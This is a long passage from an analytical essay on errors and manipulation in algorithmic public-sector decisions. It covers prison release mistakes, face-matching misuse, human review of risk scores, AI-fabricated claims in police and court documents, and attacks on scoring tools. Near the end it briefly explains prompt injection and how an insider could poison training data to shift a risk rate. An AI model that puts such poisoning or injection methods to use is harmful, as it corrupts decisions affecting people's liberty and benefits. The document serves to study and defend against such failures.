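- A clerk at Bexleyheath Magistrates' Court recorded a 20-week prison sentence as non-custodial. The offender walked free for 255 days and committed another offence before anyone noticed.
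- A father and son with the same name were co-defendants under the same case number. The court granted the son bail, staff overlooked the date of birth on the paperwork, and the prison released the father.
- Prison staff missed an earlier sentence on the record and so gave a man too much credit for time on remand. He was free for 174 days and committed a firearms offence.

Working conditions made such mistakes likely. At Hull prison, the inbox for court documents received more than 60 emails in two hours, and staff spent nearly 40% of their time searching emails, updating the prison database or sorting paper. Owens also stresses that the same miscalculations can keep people in prison too long. Those errors attract less attention, and the official count of releases excludes them.

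The AI proposals followed in November 2025, after two mistaken releases from Wandsworth prison. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, told the Lords that a digital team had gone in to look for "quick fixes" (Parallel Parliament, *Accidental Prison Releases Debate*, 2025). Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMP Wandsworth to trial AI to stop early release errors* (2025) lists ideas such as using AI to read paper documents, cross-check names for aliases and calculate release dates. By April 2026, the government had committed £10 million to AI tools and begun deploying some that extract data from documents and link aliases (Ministry of Justice, *Releases in error*, 2026).

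Recorded mistaken releases fell by 32%, to 179, in the year to March 2026. It is too early to credit AI, because the tools were only starting to reach prisons as that year ended and the Ministry had also introduced more human checks, including a unit that handled over 1,000 queries about warrants. Hourly checks in the Crown Court prevented ten mistaken releases in their first month. The total of 179 will probably rise, since some mistakes are discovered only when the person returns to custody. The Ministry has given no error rate for the AI tools.

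Their likely value depends on where the error starts. Software that sorts an overloaded inbox could well have found a warrant that staff missed. It could not have corrected the Bexleyheath record, because the clerk's entry was clear and complete but wrong, and a data extraction tool would have copied the error. Tate (2026), in *Data Quality Under the Lens*, warns that without skilled people to verify facts, the government may automate its problems instead of solving them. A looser rule for linking aliases finds more false names but also wrongly merges more people's records, such as those of that father and son. If the software wrongly linked one in 1,000 of those 57,000 people to someone else's sentence, 57 people could face a delayed release unless staff caught the mistakes.

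### Using a tool for something else

Accurate data does not help if nobody has shown that the tool works for the people or the decision in question. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), which Hamilton and Ugwudike describe, an Indigenous prisoner challenged the risk tools the prison service had applied to him. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in his favour without having to find that his scores were wrong. The law required the prison service to use accurate information, and the service could not show that his scores were accurate because nobody had tested whether the tools worked for Indigenous people.

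Using a system for a new decision can be as serious as using it on a new population. Louisiana now uses a risk score called TIGER to bar thousands of prisoners from parole, ProPublica reports, although the score ignores anything they have done to rehabilitate themselves. Its full name, Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Reentry, suggests a tool for choosing what help to offer. Fixed factors such as age at first arrest may be adequate for that purpose, but a parole board cannot use them to judge whether a prisoner has changed in 20 years.

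Police have used face-matching software to search with a photograph of someone other than the suspect. Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report for Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, describes a 2017 case in New York. A shop camera had recorded a man apparently stealing beer, but the picture was too poor to produce a useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so police searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the results and arrested him.

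The software found faces similar to Harrelson's, as it was designed to do. But two people who both resemble Harrelson may not resemble each other. If the software treats two faces as a match when the distance between them is at most 1, the suspect and the man arrested could each match Harrelson and still be as much as 2 apart, far outside the limit. In New York, the suspect's resemblance to Harrelson was itself only a detective's impression.

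Garvie also found that New York police edited photographs before searching, for example by pasting a closed mouth from another person's picture over an open one. The software then measures features that never belonged to the suspect, and the similarity score does not show this. Several American forces allowed searches with artists' sketches. In one test Garvie cites, the right person appeared among the top 200 results in only about one sketch search in 20. Police usually describe such results as leads that need corroboration. This rule is sensible, but it depends on officers being willing to doubt a match, and some have made wrongful arrests.

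### Preventing and correcting the errors

Range checks are the simplest remedy. A form can reject an impossible date of birth, or an age at first conviction higher than the person's current age. But most wrong entries look normal. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students enter 30 data sheets each, and only 0.06% of the errors were blanks or outliers. Checks that compare two records are more promising. Software that blocked a release until the date of birth on the court's paperwork matched the prisoner's would have stopped the prison from releasing the father.

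Double entry means that two people type the same data separately and resolve any differences. For yes-or-no fields with a 2% error rate, both people would enter the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time if their errors were independent. Over 30 fields, the share of cases with an undetected error would fall from 45% to about 1%. Barchard and Pace found that people who checked their entries by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than people who made no check at all. This suggests that public bodies get little protection from having an officer look over a form. Double entry takes about twice the work, so it makes most sense for a few decisive fields, such as the length of a sentence. It also can't catch errors in the source document.

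Software can find the decisive fields by recalculating the score with each answer changed in turn, then show the officer which changes would cross a threshold. If the score is 20% and the threshold is 25%, only a change that multiplies the odds by at least 1.33 could cross it. An officer might then need to verify four answers instead of 30. If Rodríguez's parole board had seen such a list, it would have known whether the disputed answer was worth investigating. Showing people the effect of each answer could also help some of them lie, so the case for openness is strongest for answers that staff can verify.

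The person assessed can often spot a plausible falsehood that software would miss. Michigan's interim review offers some evidence of this, since the agency made about 1,000 of 6,872 reversals (15%) after reaching the claimant and learning something new. But a right to respond can fail. In Michigan, letters went astray, the questionnaire did not warn that not replying would be treated as guilt, and many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline.

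A right to correct records therefore works only if people can use it before the decision takes effect, and nobody should treat silence as agreement. Staff need to correct every copy of the record and then recalculate the score, or the error will return with the next assessment. If the dispute is about a judgement, such as whether someone has a bad temper, there may be no correct answer to enter. The officer can still record the evidence for the rating and the person's objection to it, so the next reader knows the rating is disputed.

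Limits on permitted use are easier to write than to enforce. A police force can ban searches that use sketches, lookalikes or altered faces, and require officers to keep the original image with every result so that a defence lawyer can compare them. Developers can build some limits into the software, so that it gives no score to people outside the population it was tested on. The OASys sexual predictors, for example, give no score to women. Michigan went further and changed the law so that the agency may no longer find anyone guilty of fraud solely because a computer has flagged a discrepancy.

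## Officials who accept wrong outputs or reject right ones

Officials can do harm by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Michigan's new law relies on staff to catch the computer's errors. Before the law, staff at the state's unemployment agency also handled fraud findings, and the agency later reversed 44% of those findings.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as airline pilots have done when they relied on cockpit alerts instead of checking the instruments. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a tool after seeing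 it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it.

Counting how often officials agree with a tool is not enough to tell whether they rely on it too much or too little. Following a wrong score is not automation bias if nothing available would have revealed the mistake, and an official may have a good reason to override a right one. For example, a child-welfare worker may agree that a family is high-risk but override the score because a colleague investigated the family last week.

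### The argument for human review

Public bodies often defend a fallible tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The argument has four premises.

1. The reviewer has information that does not come from the tool.
2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer can recognise a wrong output.
4. The reviewer has the power to stop whatever action would follow.

If all four conditions hold, the reviewer can stop a wrong output before it harms anyone. But if each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66%. A reviewer who can overturn outputs may also overturn correct ones by mistake, which the argument doesn't account for.

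Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 60 of the tool's 100 errors and adds 45 new ones. That leaves 85 errors, so review has only reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns,

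final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces errors only if the tool's error rate, *e*, is greater than *w* / (*c* + *w*), where *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and *w* is the share of right outputs the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. For a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and replaces 5% of right ones, that threshold is about 7.7%. If developers improved the tool until it was wrong in only 5% of cases, this reviewer would raise the error rate to 6.75%.

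| Reviewer | Tool errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| The reviewer above | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| One who trusts the tool too much | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |
| One who distrusts the tool too much | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The distrustful reviewer catches the most tool errors but doubles the total number of errors. A manager who counted only the tool errors each reviewer caught would rank the distrustful reviewer best of the three.

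Review is worth much more when outputs are often wrong. The hypothetical bail tool from earlier flags 250 of 1,000 defendants, 180 of them wrongly. If a reviewer checks every flag and, as before, rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, the number of wrong flags falls from 180 to 72, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 28% to 48%. But a reviewer who sees only flags cannot catch the 30 people the tool missed, and will wrongly clear three or four people it correctly flagged.

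### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used a tool that turns records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health into a score from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the tool labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

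For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros, as if a family had no history of a particular kind. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls, covering 19 months before the county began using the tool and 17 months after. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

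| Type of call | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Recalculated score made it mandatory, before the tool arrived | 58% |
| Recalculated score made it mandatory, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Workers saw a mandatory label | 66% |
| Workers saw a mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Workers saw any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

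The first two rows show that workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. But they did not follow it blindly. When the score shown was too low, they were about twice as likely to investigate as for other calls with similar scores. Scores that were too high made less difference, except in the top band.

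The investigations also became somewhat more productive. The share that led social workers to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that workers could tell when a score was wrong. A family with a long history may seem worrying from the phone call and the database records, whatever its score. A worker who gave the score little weight would investigate that family without suspecting that the score was wrong.

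Workers probably rejected more correct mandatory labels than wrong ones. They closed 43% of the calls that had the label by mistake, but they also closed 34% of all calls with the label. About two in five labels would have had to be wrong for most of those closures to have corrected a mistake, which seems unlikely because the displayed scores were usually right or nearly right. The workers' decisions may still have been sound, since the recalculated score is itself only an estimate and a high score is only one reason to investigate.

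The hotline also met the conditions for good review unusually well. Workers heard the calls themselves and could open the original records, which still held the correct information when the score was wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers hired later would do as well.

### Judges, laboratories and the field

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human errors had put wrong figures into sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. The Allegheny workers did roughly the reverse, mostly correcting scores that understated the risk, possibly because hotline workers particularly fear missing a child in danger, while judges are reluctant to impose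 a longer sentence than they think someone deserves. Whatever the reason, a single figure for how often reviewers catch errors can hide a tendency to catch one kind and miss the other.

Bail tools have also changed judges' decisions less than their supporters hoped. Some studies found that the tools did not reduce detention and others found a small reduction, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions overall and did not measurably improve their accuracy.

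Laboratory experiments often find stronger biases than the Allegheny study did. Participants have overridden highly reliable predictions, and some have knowingly accepted lower accuracy in exchange for a little control over the result. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, many preferred human judgement even when the evidence they had showed that the algorithm was better.

Part of the difference is that participants in experiments know less than officials do. They typically read a short description with much the same facts the algorithm used, so they have little basis for correcting it, whereas an Allegheny worker had the call and the full records. The speed of feedback also matters. An experimenter can tell participants within seconds that a prediction was wrong, which may encourage aversion to the algorithm, while a probation officer may wait two years to find out and may have changed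 jobs by then.

The type of task also affects which bias appears. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where a careful person could find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about people, where even the best forecast will often be wrong. Police who use face matching, which is closer to diagnosis, may therefore need to guard against accepting wrong outputs, while probation services that use reoffending scores may need to guard against rejecting right ones.

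Experiments are better for finding causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time. They can also deliberately show participants false scores, which would be unethical with hotline workers. But participants judging imaginary families have little at stake, and earlier research found that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. Field results are therefore a better guide to what trained staff elsewhere will do, if those staff have similar information and time.

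### Checks that depend on the same evidence

A second check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Software had matched a frame from a shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor had then picked him out of a photographic line-up. She had seen only the camera footage, not the theft. Williams was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody.

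The line-up was close to a repeat of the search, although it looked like independent confirmation. Software that searches millions of photographs for the face most like the suspect's will often find a lookalike if the suspect isn't among them. A witness who compares that lookalike with five less similar men is likely to choose him. An alibi or phone location data would have been a much better check, because neither depends on what Williams looks like. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

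West Midlands Police had plenty of independent information but did not use it properly. In October 2025 the force recommended excluding Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match at Aston Villa. Its written report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on events at sports grounds, mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary.

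The invented match did not cause the ban, because the group decided on 16 October and the report was for its meeting on 24 October. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October, before that decision, contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. One was that people "were thrown into the river". The later report blamed Maccabi fans for this, but Dutch official reports, which the force had, recorded only one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter.

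Several people could have caught the mistakes. The force's intelligence unit did not validate all the material, senior officers approved the report, and the advisory group did not challenge it enough. If four reviewers each miss 40% of errors and check independently, fewer than 3% of errors get through, but 40% get through if the last three don't check because they assume the first has.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Cooke concluded that the force suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports an existing belief. Officers also made mistakes that did not obviously involve AI. The report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. A false output that fits what officials already think is especially dangerous because they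 have no reason to check it.

The force was also slow to establish where the false match had come from, and nobody can review AI material properly without knowing that it came from AI. Its chief constable told MPs in December 2025 that the match did not come from an AI search, and in January that the force did not use AI. He later apologised. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not told him about it at first.

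### False legal material in court

Lawyers and judges can look up a cited case in minutes, yet false citations keep reaching the courts. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. These problems included invented case law, nonexistent statutes and AI-written witness statements. In October, barrister Matthew Lee's count of false citations and similar errors reached 100 cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). His total is higher partly because it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases. Neither figure can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and litigants wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

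A supervisor can sign a document without checking it. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which a junior solicitor did research and wrote to the court using a tool that the firm was piloting. Two letters containing false information reached the judge. The High Court publicly criticised the firm, a senior associate and a partner.

Over two months in late 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases, including one about a man's petition for release from jail, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that an appeals court has appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the district attorney. Madison Maxwell, the former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, says that a supervisor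 encouraged staff to use AI without any policy or training, then refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. Maxwell was defending herself against sanctions, so her account needs checking. If it is true, the office lacked a reviewer with enough time and a way for staff to correct errors they found.

AI can also slow review by producing more to read. The president of the Law Society told the Guardian that people who represent themselves now submit "a rambling 60 pages" where a lawyer would have written three.

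Review worked in one recent case, in which a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The sentencing judge relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually described, including that the attacker wore a balaclava. The appeal judges called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but found that the statement had not increased the sentence (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). It helped the judge that the statement read like a speech, and a plainly written falsehood would have been much harder to spot.

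### A gun alert that staff had already cancelled

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that checks images from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun at Kenwood High School. Reviewers recognised the error within two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

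| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police officer review and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Police pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen and handcuffed him. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had not seen the cancellation, and found no evidence of racial bias in the system. The safety team could cancel the alert in the software but could not stop everyone who had already received it from acting on it.

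Four current and former students sued the school board, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They allege that the software's confidence was 90% and that Omnilert's own human reviewers looked at the image and passed it on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has tested these claims. If Omnilert's reviewers did pass the image on, people reviewed it twice and reached opposite conclusions. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the schools had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The timeline suggests that they did have a procedure, but that a single missed message could make it fail.

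Reviewers in a system this large are also likely to become complacent. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, reviewers would see about 19 a day and might go months without seeing a real gun. They could easily start cancelling alerts out of habit. The principal made the opposite mistake by treating an unconfirmed alert as real.

The schools responded mainly with retraining. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year, and told the schools to reconsider how many people receive alerts. The second recommendation is more promising, because a principal who never receives an unchecked alert cannot act on one. Where wider warnings are necessary, the cancellation should go to the same people by the same route, and a police dispatcher should ask whether the safety team has confirmed the alert. Asking would take seconds, but in a real shooting even a short delay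 could lead to deaths. Dispatchers would therefore need a rule for cases where nobody answers.

### Training and planted errors

Training works best when it gives staff practice in judging cases without the tool. The Allegheny workers had that experience before they started using the tool, but new recruits may never get it unless managers arrange it. For example, a service could hide the scores on a trainee's first hundred cases and on a few each month afterwards.

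Managers can test whether training has worked by giving staff practice cases that mix correct outputs with planted errors, then measuring the share of errors staff catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overturn. Measuring a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 90 planted errors, so a small office would have to pool its results with others. The practice cases must never reach anyone who could act on them, and staff may be more alert if they know they are being tested.

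### Recorded reasons

Requiring officials to give reasons makes them answerable for their decisions, which should reduce automation bias. It also lets analysts check later whether overrides improved anything. But many systems require a reason only when an official disagrees with the tool. This gives busy staff an incentive to agree, because disagreeing means writing a paragraph instead of clicking once. Allegheny similarly required a supervisor's approval only for disagreeing with the tool, although workers still closed a third of the calls labelled mandatory.

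Making overrides harder can sometimes reduce errors overall. If it cut the share of errors caught in the earlier example from 60% to 40%, but cut wrongful overrides from 5% to 2%, the final error rate would fall from 8.5% to 7.8%. However, 20 more people in every 1,000 would suffer an error that a reviewer could have caught. It would be fairer to require officials to give a short reason for every override and for a random sample of agreements. Each reason should include a fact about the case, since "I agree with the assessment" could apply to anyone.

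### Deciding before seeing the score

An official who records a provisional decision before seeing the tool's score cannot have copied that decision from the tool. If the official alone would be wrong in 20% of cases and the tool in 10%, and their errors are independent, they would agree in 740 of 1,000 cases and be wrong in only 20 of those. The other 260 cases would need review.

In those 260 cases, the tool would be right 180 times and the official 80 times. A second reviewer would have to be right more than 69% of the time to do better than always accepting the tool's answer. A reviewer who was right 80% of the time would lower the overall error rate to 7.2%.

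An official's errors and a tool's errors are rarely independent, because both may rely on the same wrong record. The method also takes more time, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. It therefore best suits decisions such as detention, where a mistake is serious and an official has to read the file anyway. It makes little sense for a gun alert, where the first judgement has to be quick and is about the image itself.

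### Mandatory source checks

The most reliable safeguard for factual claims is to make someone open the original source. Checking a fixture list would have shown in a minute that the West Ham match never took place. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* quotes judges as saying that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, guidance issued in October 2025 tells judges to ask what checks people have made when a document appears to have been written by a chatbot.

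The checker has to read the source as well as confirm that it exists. Dolan and Hill say that invented authorities are the worst examples, but AI more often cites real cases that are irrelevant or never considered the point in question. A useful rule for police reports and court documents would be to attach the relevant passage to each important claim and name the person who checked the claim, who should not be the document's author because the author may already believe it.

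Declarations are a weaker safeguard. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has recommended that witnesses of fact sign a statement that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their evidence. This would discourage careless use and make dishonesty easier to punish, but signatories may not know that AI was used. The chief constable of West Midlands Police, for example, sincerely but wrongly told MPs that his force did not use AI.

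An officer can catch some bad input data by checking the convictions and dates behind a risk score, but this cannot settle whether the score is right, because no record shows what someone will do next year. To judge whether the person is more or less dangerous than the score suggests, the officer needs evidence that the formula did not use, such as a new job or a serious threat made last week.

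## Deliberate manipulation of scores, face matching and evidence checks

An officer who phones a defendant's employer may find that an answer on the form is false, either by mistake or because the defendant lied. Honest mistakes occur in important and unimportant answers alike, while a liar falsifies the ones that will change the result. A tool that copes well with random mistakes can therefore still be easy to manipulate.

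### Who might attack a system, and how

Security researchers describe an adversary by goal, knowledge and access. In public decisions, the adversary could be the person being judged, an official, a vendor or an outsider.

| Adversary | Possible goal | Likely knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judged | Get a lower risk score or a benefit | Rumours, a lawyer's advice or a published rule | Their own answers, documents and photographs |
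| Official | Help or harm someone, or win votes | The questions and sometimes the formula | Records and data entry |
| Vendor | Make a product look more accurate | Everything about the product | Code, training data and often test results |
| Outsider | Pass as someone else or discredit a case | What the system accepts and rejects | Images and documents sent to the system |

Keeping outsiders out of the database does nothing about an official who has the password.

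The simplest attack is to change an input. A defendant may hide drug use, or someone may hold another person's photograph up to a camera. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a language model reads, is another example.

An adversary can instead corrupt the training data. An official or a vendor could do this, but a defendant would find it very hard. Suppose 20 of 100,000 records concern people with a rare combination of facts, and 10 of those 20 people reoffended. Adding 20 false records of similar people who did not reoffend would cut the group's recorded reoffending rate from 50% to 25%, while enlarging the dataset by only 0.02%.

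People game a known rule when they adjust their answers or behavior to suit it, which they can do without lying. If a benefit stops at a certain income, someone may work fewer hours to stay below the limit and report those hours truthfully.

### The largest loss from a limited change

Researchers usually measure vulnerability to changed inputs by the worst result an adversary can cause. For a person with facts *x* and true outcome *y*, and a model *f*,

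worst loss = the largest value of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over every change *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *δ* lists the change to each input, ‖*δ*‖ measures the overall size of these changes and *ε* is the limit on that size. *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer, as before. Averaging the worst loss over all cases gives the robust error when the set of conditions consists of these attacks.

If a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an adversary who can change each input by at most *ε* can change the score by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. With weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and a limit of 0.1, the maximum change is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1. To lower the score by that much, the adversary reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.1.

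The same sum explains why images are so vulnerable. Suppose a logistic regression classifies images of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 1% of its range, and lowering every other pixel by the same amount, adds 1 to the total and multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.7. A person would probably not notice the change.

### Which answers on a form can change

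An attack on an image can combine thousands of tiny changes, but a form may have only 20 fields, and some of them can't change by small amounts. For example, a person can't have 4.03 previous convictions or be 1% more employed. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that attack methods designed for images often produce such impossible entries when researchers apply them to tables of data. Some evaluations have counted these entries as successful attacks. *CaFA* (2025) proposes a more realistic attack for testing, in which changes must follow the database's rules and the effort they need is taken into account.

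For a risk form, then, the limit should be a budget of effort or risk, not a distance:

lowest reachable score = the smallest value of score(*x* + *a*) over every possible set of changes *a* that costs no more than *B*.

Suppose a tool adds up points and flags anyone with 10 or more. A defendant's true answers come to 13.

| Fact | Points | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Four previous convictions | 6 | Someone with access to police records |
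| Aged under 25 | 2 | Someone with access to police records |
| No job | 2 | The defendant, at interview |
| Regular drug use | 2 | The defendant, at interview |
| No fixed address | 1 | The defendant, at interview |

No single lie gets the defendant below 10, but lying about both the job and the drugs brings the total to 9. If staff check jobs against payslips, the other two lies together bring it only to 10, so the tool still flags the defendant. Checking one answer therefore stops the attack, even though the other two remain easy to falsify.

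Silva and colleagues have released a free testing tool, AURORA, that runs five kinds of attack on a model and reports both the overall result and the result of the most effective attacks. For decisions about liberty, the second result is more useful. AURORA can round numbers that must be whole and keep each person in only one category. It also gives less weight to attacks that move a record far from the original. An otherwise valid attack at twice the permitted distance counts a tenth as much as one within it.

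That discount is sensible for detecting intrusions into computer networks, which Silva and colleagues tested, but it fits interviews less well. Inventing ten years of steady work changes a record much more than inventing one year, but may take no more effort. A probation service that used AURORA would need to add its own list of who can change each answer and how much effort that would take.

### Lying about a job and getting one

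The defendant in the example could also lower the score by finding a job. The theory of strategic classification studies how people respond to a rule that judges them. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formalising it. In their version, people change their facts at a cost in order to get a better decision, but the true outcome stays the same. A person with facts *x* chooses the action *a* that maximises

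*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*),

where *f* is now the value to that person of the decision and *c* is the cost of the action.

Suppose a scheme accepts anyone with 50 points, and a place is worth £1,000 to each applicant. If faking a point costs £100, anyone with between 40 and 50 genuine points gains by faking the rest. The managers could raise the threshold to 60, so that only people with more than 50 genuine points would gain by reaching it. But an applicant with 55 genuine points who refuses to lie would then lose a place they deserve.

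This solution treats every response to the rule as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking whether the response changes the true outcome. If *Y* is 1 when someone stays out of trouble and 0 when they do not,

improvement = average *Y* after people respond to the rule − average *Y* before.

A rule encourages improvement if this is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Suppose 100 defendants have no job and 30 of them would offend, while defendants with jobs and similar records offend at a rate of 20%. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 respond to the tool.

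| What the 50 defendants do | Offenders predicted among the 100 | Actual offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Get jobs, and work reduces their offending | 25 | 25 |
| Get jobs, but work makes no difference | 25 | 30 |
| Lie about having jobs | 25 | 30 |

Employment could predict less offending without reducing it if, say, people with settled lives were both more likely to find jobs and less likely to offend. Defendants who got jobs would then distort the scores as much as those who lied, and under Miller and colleagues' definition both responses would count as gaming. That definition reasonably describes the effect on predictions, but it is a poor guide to blame, because a court can punish a defendant for lying but can hardly punish one for getting a job that did not lower their risk of offending.

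Public bodies therefore need to find out both whether the answer is true and whether work reduces offending. Checking payslips can settle the first question, but the second requires evidence about cause and effect, such as a trial that offers job support to some people at random. Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

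A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses a fact that does not cause the outcome it predicts. A drug test result does not make anyone offend, but the easiest way to pass a well-supervised test may be to stop taking drugs. Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on whether real change takes less effort than faking. In the linear model in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), the interesting cases are those where faking a fact gives the largest change in score for the effort involved, such as claiming a job when nobody checks. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the underlying problem is that the model receives only what people report, while their true qualification depends on which changes were real.

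People close to a threshold have the most reason to cheat. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. People further away choose to improve if improvement is easy enough, but if it is very hard, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. These mathematical results assume that people calculate what they stand to gain and lose, and defendants may not behave that way. Still, the results suggest that in a town with no jobs, a tool that rewards employment will mostly encourage people to lie about having work.

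### Welfare scores in Colombia

There is strong evidence from Colombia of score manipulation around a threshold, although officials rather than claimants seem to have done much of it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines the country's first Census of the Poor, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Municipal staff interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education, household and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

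The central government gave municipal officials the formula sometime after July 1997. In the 2010 working version of the study, which covers about 18 million people, Camacho and Conover found no clear jump in the scores at 47 before 1998. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

They then looked for innocent explanations. A recession might have made more people poor, but the jump did not appear when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. It also did not appear across the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, so the formula itself was not producing it. They also found no sign that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

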